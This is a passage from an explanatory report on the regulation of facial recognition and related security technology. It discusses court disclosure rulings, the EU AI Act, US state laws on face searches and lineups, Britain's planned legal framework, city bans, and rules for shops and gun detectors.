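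The court disagreed and ordered prosecutors to disclose the software, its version and known error rates, the gallery, the operator, and how police had used the search. It said that this basic information would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. One of the two candidate lists ranked Miles eighth out of ten. His lawyers could use this to suggest that police overlooked another suspect, to question the investigation, or to challenge the witnesses who identified him.

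If prosecutors show a good reason to protect source code or other trade secrets, however, a defendant must demonstrate a "particularized need" for them, for example through an expert's evidence. Miles's lawyer admitted not knowing whether the source code would help, so the court left the question for later.

For many defendants, the candidate list will probably be more useful than the source code. In Robert Williams's case, the list would have shown that his photo ranked ninth and that his newer licence photo was missing. The code for a face recognition model may reveal little about its errors, because they depend largely on the numbers the model learned in training. Independent test results would be easier for a jury to understand than the code.

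Even an order for disclosure may fail if nobody kept records. In Miles's case, prosecutors produced four pages of results, but the New Jersey State Police found no record that anyone had requested the search. The public defender's office told the court it was "very unclear" where the results had come from.

### The limits of lawsuits

Lawsuits usually compensate people only after they have lost their freedom, often years later. Williams waited almost four and a half years from his arrest to his settlement. Some lawsuits also seek to prevent future arrests. Dillon, for example, has asked the court for a permanent injunction requiring the authorities in Jacksonville and Jacksonville Beach to change their practices. Regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue, as the FTC did against Rite Aid.

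None of these rulings required a developer to change its training data. The cases were against police officers, police forces and cities, or concerned what prosecutors must disclose. A developer may still improve its software if customers demand better test results, and the Bridges ruling gives British police a legal reason to demand them.

The biggest obstacle is that people may never learn about the search. Criminal Legal News warns that once police have a suspect and find physical evidence, the official account of the investigation can leave out the software. In an Ohio murder case, the ACLU of Ohio argues that Cleveland police concealed their reliance on a face search when they applied for a search warrant. New Jersey's disclosure rule helps people charged there, but not someone police questioned and released or a shopper a guard turned away. They may have no reason to suspect that software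 was involved.

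## Laws and rules for police and security use

Legislators can set rules before anyone is harmed, which courts rarely do. Some rules cover the data and testing behind the software. Others require police to have more evidence before acting on a match, make them record and disclose their searches, or ban certain uses. The European Union has one law for all its member states, and the British government plans to introduce one for England and Wales. The United States has no general federal law on police face searches, so the rules depend on the state and sometimes the city.

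### Training data under the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets rules for the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, which include software that identifies people at a distance. The current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires this data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them.

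Article 10 does not define "sufficiently representative", but it ties the term to the system's purpose. The data must suit the people on whom the system will be used and take account of the setting, so a developer of police software would have good reason to include dim security camera stills. The article does not require groups of equal size, so a developer could argue that a minority making up 4 percent of a country's population needs only 4 percent of the training data. As explained earlier, that may be far too little for the software to learn to tell members of that minority apart. The separate duty to correct biases might require more, but regulators and courts have yet to decide.

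The training experiments suggest that Article 10 would help most where a developer has almost left a group out of the training data. It would probably not remove the gap in false matches, since models trained on balanced data still made more errors for some groups than others. The article sets no maximum error rate for any group.

Developers originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, is now 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some products already on the market have a further grace period. It is too early to judge the requirement by its results.

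The amendments also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers need to know each person's ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, and EU law restricts the use of that information. The change makes testing easier, but it may lead more companies to label people by race, a practice that some critics of balanced datasets oppose.

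### Mandatory tests of error rates

A law can also regulate errors and leave developers to decide how to reduce them. Washington State's 2020 law on government use of facial recognition requires suppliers to let outsiders test their software for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. Testers only need access to the software, so they can do this even when the training data is secret.

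A law that sets an accuracy standard for facial recognition can fail if it specifies the wrong measure. Virginia's 2022 law requires police software to have found at least 98 percent of true matches in a NIST test, with "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. That percentage doesn't measure how often the software picks out an innocent person. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software used to search Britain's police database would have met a 98 percent standard with almost no variation between ethnic groups. Yet about one in ten of its searches for Black women who were not in the gallery returned someone else.

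The British government plans to make independent testing compulsory. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises rigorous tests for bias by age, gender and race, but does not specify which errors the tests must measure or how large a difference between groups would disqualify a product. The most useful requirement would be a limit on the false positive rate for the worst-affected group, at the threshold police use.

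The rule needs to include the threshold because police can change it after a test, as British police chiefs did with the database software in 2024. The Home Office describes the replacement algorithm, which forces can introduce from 2027, as "without bias", but in the National Physical Laboratory's test that was true only within a range of thresholds. If a law approved the algorithm without specifying the threshold, police could choose one outside that range.

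Sue Daley of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, told the Home Office that the association's members support clear and consistent rules, which they see as crucial for keeping public support.

### Rules against relying on a match alone

Most police policies describe a face recognition match as only an investigative lead. Some laws make this binding. In Washington State, police may not use a face search as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland's 2024 law has a similar rule and requires additional, independently obtained evidence.

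These laws would prohibit an arrest like the one Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges, in which a detective had no evidence except the search result. They may not prevent an arrest after a lineup, because police can argue that the witness's choice is additional evidence.

Two relevant provisions of the EU's AI Act will also apply from December 2027. Article 14(5) requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. A second reviewer helps, but both would be comparing the same faces and could make the same mistake about a close lookalike. Article 26(10) bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the basis of a retrospective search, but it does not define what else they need.

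#### Indiana's rule on lineups

An Indiana law that Governor Mike Braun signed on 1 May 2025 bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect they identified through facial recognition "unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. Counsel Stack's *Use of facial recognition technology* gives the full text of the rule.

Better training data cannot replace this rule. It might make these errors less frequent or spread them more evenly between groups, but even software that treated every group equally would select people because they resemble the culprit. A witness viewing a lineup might then pick an innocent lookalike for the same reason the software did.

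The lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues allows an estimate of the benefit. If a search has a 50 percent chance of having found the culprit, a witness's choice raises that chance to 73 percent at the rates measured with the largest gallery. If police first find other evidence that raises the chance to 90 percent, the same choice raises it to 96 percent. The improvement comes from holding lineups only for people who are more likely to be guilty, since witnesses in this example are no better at telling lookalikes apart.

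Indiana Courts (2025) reports that public defenders, the Indiana Innocence Project, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and a man cleared of a crime all testified for Indiana's bill. Prosecutors were neutral, and the committee approved it 9–0. The facial recognition rule was part of a wider reform of eyewitness evidence, which may have helped it pass. *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* (Sanford, 2025) reports that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 70 percent of more than 375 US convictions later overturned by DNA evidence.

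The reform also requires police to tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup, to record how confident witnesses are, and to use fillers who fit the witness's description. The last requirement may do little after a face search, because the software's candidate may share features with the culprit that the witness never mentioned, such as the shape of the eyes and nose, while the fillers only have to fit a description such as "a heavy man with a short beard". According to Indiana Courts, the bill that passed the committee also required a recent photo of the suspect. Such a rule would have prevented Detroit police from using an eight-year-old photo of Porcha Woodruff.

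Indiana's rule has several weaknesses:

- It does not define "other evidence". An officer might count a personal opinion that the two faces look alike, which would add nothing independent of the suspect's appearance.
- It covers lineups but not arrests. It would not have stopped the arrests of Nijeer Parks or Randal Quran Reid, in which officers compared the photos themselves.
- It sets no penalty for a breach. The Indiana General Assembly's *Indiana 2025 SB0141 Comm Sub* (2025), a committee version of the bill, allowed defendants to use a breach of the lineup rules to support a claim of mistaken identification. That helps only people who are already facing trial.
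- The person running the lineup may know who the suspect is and could unintentionally influence the witness. Sanford reports that the Innocence Project, which campaigned for the law, will keep pressing for lineups run by someone who does not know.

The wording does have the advantage of applying whenever facial recognition has identified the suspect, whoever ran the search. It would therefore seem to cover a case like Kimberlee Williams's, where someone on a private email list supplied the name, provided the police knew how that person had found it.

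The Florida Senate's *SB 1202* (2026) and the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 875* (2026) proposed a stricter version that would require police to have a basis for suspicion "independent of the use of facial recognition technology". This would make it harder to count an officer's second look at the software's candidate as corroboration. The rule could have protected Robert Dillon, whose photo Jacksonville Beach police showed to a witness without such a basis. Robert Williams's settlement with Detroit contains a similar restriction.

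No Indiana court or agency has published figures showing whether the rule has reduced wrongful arrests. The rule might also prevent some correct identifications, when a witness could have recognised the culprit but police had no other evidence. Police would have to record the lineups they did not hold, and what happened in those investigations, to measure both effects.

### Logging searches and telling defendants

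Rules about evidence are hard to enforce if no one knows that police ran a facial recognition search. Washington State requires agencies to keep records that allow an audit, and to tell defendants before trial if they used the technology on them. Maryland requires prosecutors to disclose the system used, the databases searched and the results that led to further investigation. Maryland police must also publish yearly figures on their searches.

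Disclosure rules can help defence lawyers find warning signs that police missed, such as a low rank on the candidate list. But they do not help people whom police question and release. A rule requiring police to notify anyone they investigated because of a false match would cover these people, although police would probably want to delay the notice until the investigation ended.

If every US police force published how many searches it ran and how many people it wrongly investigated, researchers could calculate the error rate that case reports cannot provide. Counts of searches and possible matches alone are not enough to calculate it, as the British inspectorate's figures show. Logging rules also work only if officers follow them, and the inspectorate found that British police did not always record their searches.

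### Britain's planned law and watchdog

On 4 November 2026, the British government announced a statutory framework for police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for users, and a single independent body to take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs. That body would monitor compliance and enforce standards, and in what the government calls extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

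The government also plans a binding code of practice for police, and a law requiring facial recognition to be "intelligence led and proportionate". Police could use it only when they believe wanted people might be in an area. That condition suits live cameras much better than retrospective searches, which compare a picture with a database regardless of who is nearby. The Home Office's announcement includes no rule about what evidence police need before arresting someone a search has found or putting them in a lineup. The code could add one, and the case of Alvi Choudhury is a strong reason to do so.

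The rules would cover England and Wales and form part of the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In Scotland, the biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, is still calling for a law on live facial recognition, according to O'Sullivan's *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation* (2026).

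William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a technology was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. He had seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways, which supports the case for a national standard.

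To detect the causes of wrongful identification, a watchdog would need the power to inspect search logs, and staff who could tell a false positive rate from a true match rate. If it only read policies, it would probably not notice that a police force had lowered its match threshold. An injunction is too drastic for most problems, such as poor record-keeping, so a watchdog with no other serious penalty may hesitate to use it.

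Many respondents to the consultation agreed that the present law was inadequate, but for different reasons. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation argues in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the law does not give police enough confidence to use the technology, or the public enough confidence that police use it responsibly. In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supports police use if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent, and wants data protection law to remain central.

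Civil society groups mostly want tighter limits than the government has announced. Liberty (2026), a civil rights organisation, prefers a law modelled on the EU's, with a short list of permitted purposes and independent authorisation for the most intrusive uses. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for a ban in most cases. In a joint letter in June, other digital rights groups set out what they considered the minimum protections (Computer Weekly, *Civil society*, 2026).

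### Limits on live identification

The EU's AI Act generally prohibits police from identifying people live in public places. It allows three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

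National law must permit the system's use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. In an emergency, police can start using the system and apply for approval within 24 hours. They may use it only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, so a London-style deployment at a crime hotspot, with a long watchlist, would probably not qualify.

Fewer live deployments expose fewer passers-by to false alerts, however accurate the software is. But all known US wrongful arrests involving facial recognition began with retrospective searches, which the EU AI Act regulates less strictly. Article 26(10) requires approval for a retrospective search for a particular suspect, but exempts the initial identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. That exemption would probably cover running a shoplifter's picture through a database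 to obtain a name, as Michigan police did in Robert Williams's case.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but enforcement has been slow. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action under any of the Act's bans. It says the bans became enforceable in August 2025, while a European Commission report on the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses gives August 2026. The dates differ because the Act's penalties took effect in 2025 and its market surveillance rules a year later. Some countries were still choosing their enforcement authorities when the Commission wrote its report.

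### Bans in American cities

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston and several other cities followed. San Francisco's ban also covers information obtained from the technology, which matters because police often run searches for one another. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, for example, supplied the name that led Jacksonville Beach police to Dillon. If a city only forbids its police to own the software, officers can ask a neighbouring force to run the search.

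Some governments have relaxed their bans on facial recognition. New Orleans banned it in 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with testing rules, also in 2022. Members of Congress introduced bills for a national moratorium in 2020, 2021 and 2023, but none passed.

#### The arguments for and against a ban

A ban is simple, so it leaves officers less room for mistakes or evasion than a rule that makes them decide whether a lineup counts as corroboration. It would also have prevented the wrongful arrests, since none of those arrested would have been suspects without the search. It is the only measure that satisfies people who object even to correct identification, for example at a protest. Big Brother Watch (2026) called the planned national expansion of facial recognition "one of the most significant threats to civil liberties"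 in British policing history.

Police defend the technology as a way to find dangerous people. The Home Office reports that the fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests, including of suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. It also reports a 21 percent fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls, but without a comparison area, the fall cannot be attributed to the cameras. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, called live facial recognition a "step change" like fingerprints and DNA.

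The Home Office's figures also show why the list of permitted purposes matters. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their legal conditions. The cameras apparently identified all 86 correctly, but the other 79 were not arrested for a breach. Some people will see these stops as a sensible check on high-risk offenders and others as a burden on people who were following the rules, and error rates cannot settle that disagreement.

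Police might have found some of the arrested suspects without face searches, but probably not all of them, so a ban would probably leave some suspects uncaught. The present system has led to wrongful arrests. Weighing these harms would require knowing how many serious cases only a face search could have solved, and no government has published that number.

A middle course is to allow searches only for serious crimes. Maryland limits them to a list of mostly serious offences. Such a limit might have spared Robert Williams, Angela Lipps, Kimberlee Williams and Osorio, whose cases involved theft or fraud, though that would depend on how the list treated large frauds. It would not have protected Woodruff, whom police suspected of carjacking. Britain has not decided how serious a crime must be to justify using facial recognition. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police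 to use live facial recognition over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, but almost any limit would exclude that.

### Bans on predicting crime and labelling race

The AI Act prohibits systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

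The word "solely" leaves a large loophole in the ban. Chicago's heat list used previous arrests and shooting injuries, and a developer could argue that such records are facts about crime rather than profiling. Police might also claim that a person made the assessment because an officer briefly reviewed it. The ban does not cover software that predicts where crime will happen, so biased arrest records can still distort predictions about neighbourhoods.

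The Act also bans software that uses biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation. *Article 5 prohibited AI practices* exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired image collections and some categorising of biometric data by law enforcement. The first exemption allows developers to sort photos by ethnicity to test for bias. The second could weaken protection against systems like the "Uyghur alarm", depending on how courts read it.

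### Shops, schools and threat detectors

Fewer rules apply specifically to private security, and most of them concern consent and notice. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting face data and lets people sue companies that do not. New York City requires shops that use facial recognition to put up a sign. Neither rule requires a shop to test its software for false matches or to have good evidence before adding someone to a watchlist. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, with a few exceptions.

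The EU's ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement. A shop that scans its customers must instead comply with data protection law, and with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems once they apply. The British government has promised a separate legal code for businesses that use facial recognition against crime. Shoppers have the same interest in not being misidentified whether police or private users own the camera, and Page argues in *Two cameras, two rules* that both should follow consistent standards in public spaces.

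A code for shops would need to regulate the watchlist as well as the software. More accurate software would not have helped Danielle Horan, who was on the list because of a false report. She needed a rule requiring evidence before someone is added to the list, and a quick way to challenge her entry. Webster has asked how the government will enforce the new code in the commercial sector. None of the laws described here gives shoppers a protection like Indiana's by requiring guards to have some evidence beyond an alert before accusing anyone.

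Threat detectors have even less regulation. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers biometric systems and several police tools, but does not name gun-detection cameras. Because these cameras do not identify people, Article 10 probably does not apply to them. New York State banned facial recognition in schools in 2023 but left schools free to use gun detection. The FTC's order against Evolv relied on a general law against deceptive marketing and set no accuracy standard.

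Britain may extend its legal framework beyond facial recognition. The Home Office's consultation asked about software that infers emotions, analyses behaviour, or recognises clothing, vehicles and belongings, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the law to cover any police tool that classifies or profiles people, and to apply to other public bodies that enforce the law, such as local councils and the tax authority.

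A rule for gun detectors could borrow from those for face searches and require a trained person to confirm an alert before anyone calls armed police. It could also require any cancellation to reach everyone who received the alert. At Kenwood High School, the principal acted on an alert that reviewers had already dismissed, so the second requirement could have prevented the armed stop. For number-plate readers, a rule could require officers to compare the plate and the vehicle with the alert before stopping anyone, unless there is an immediate danger. That check would have cleared Denise Green and Brittney Gilliam within seconds.
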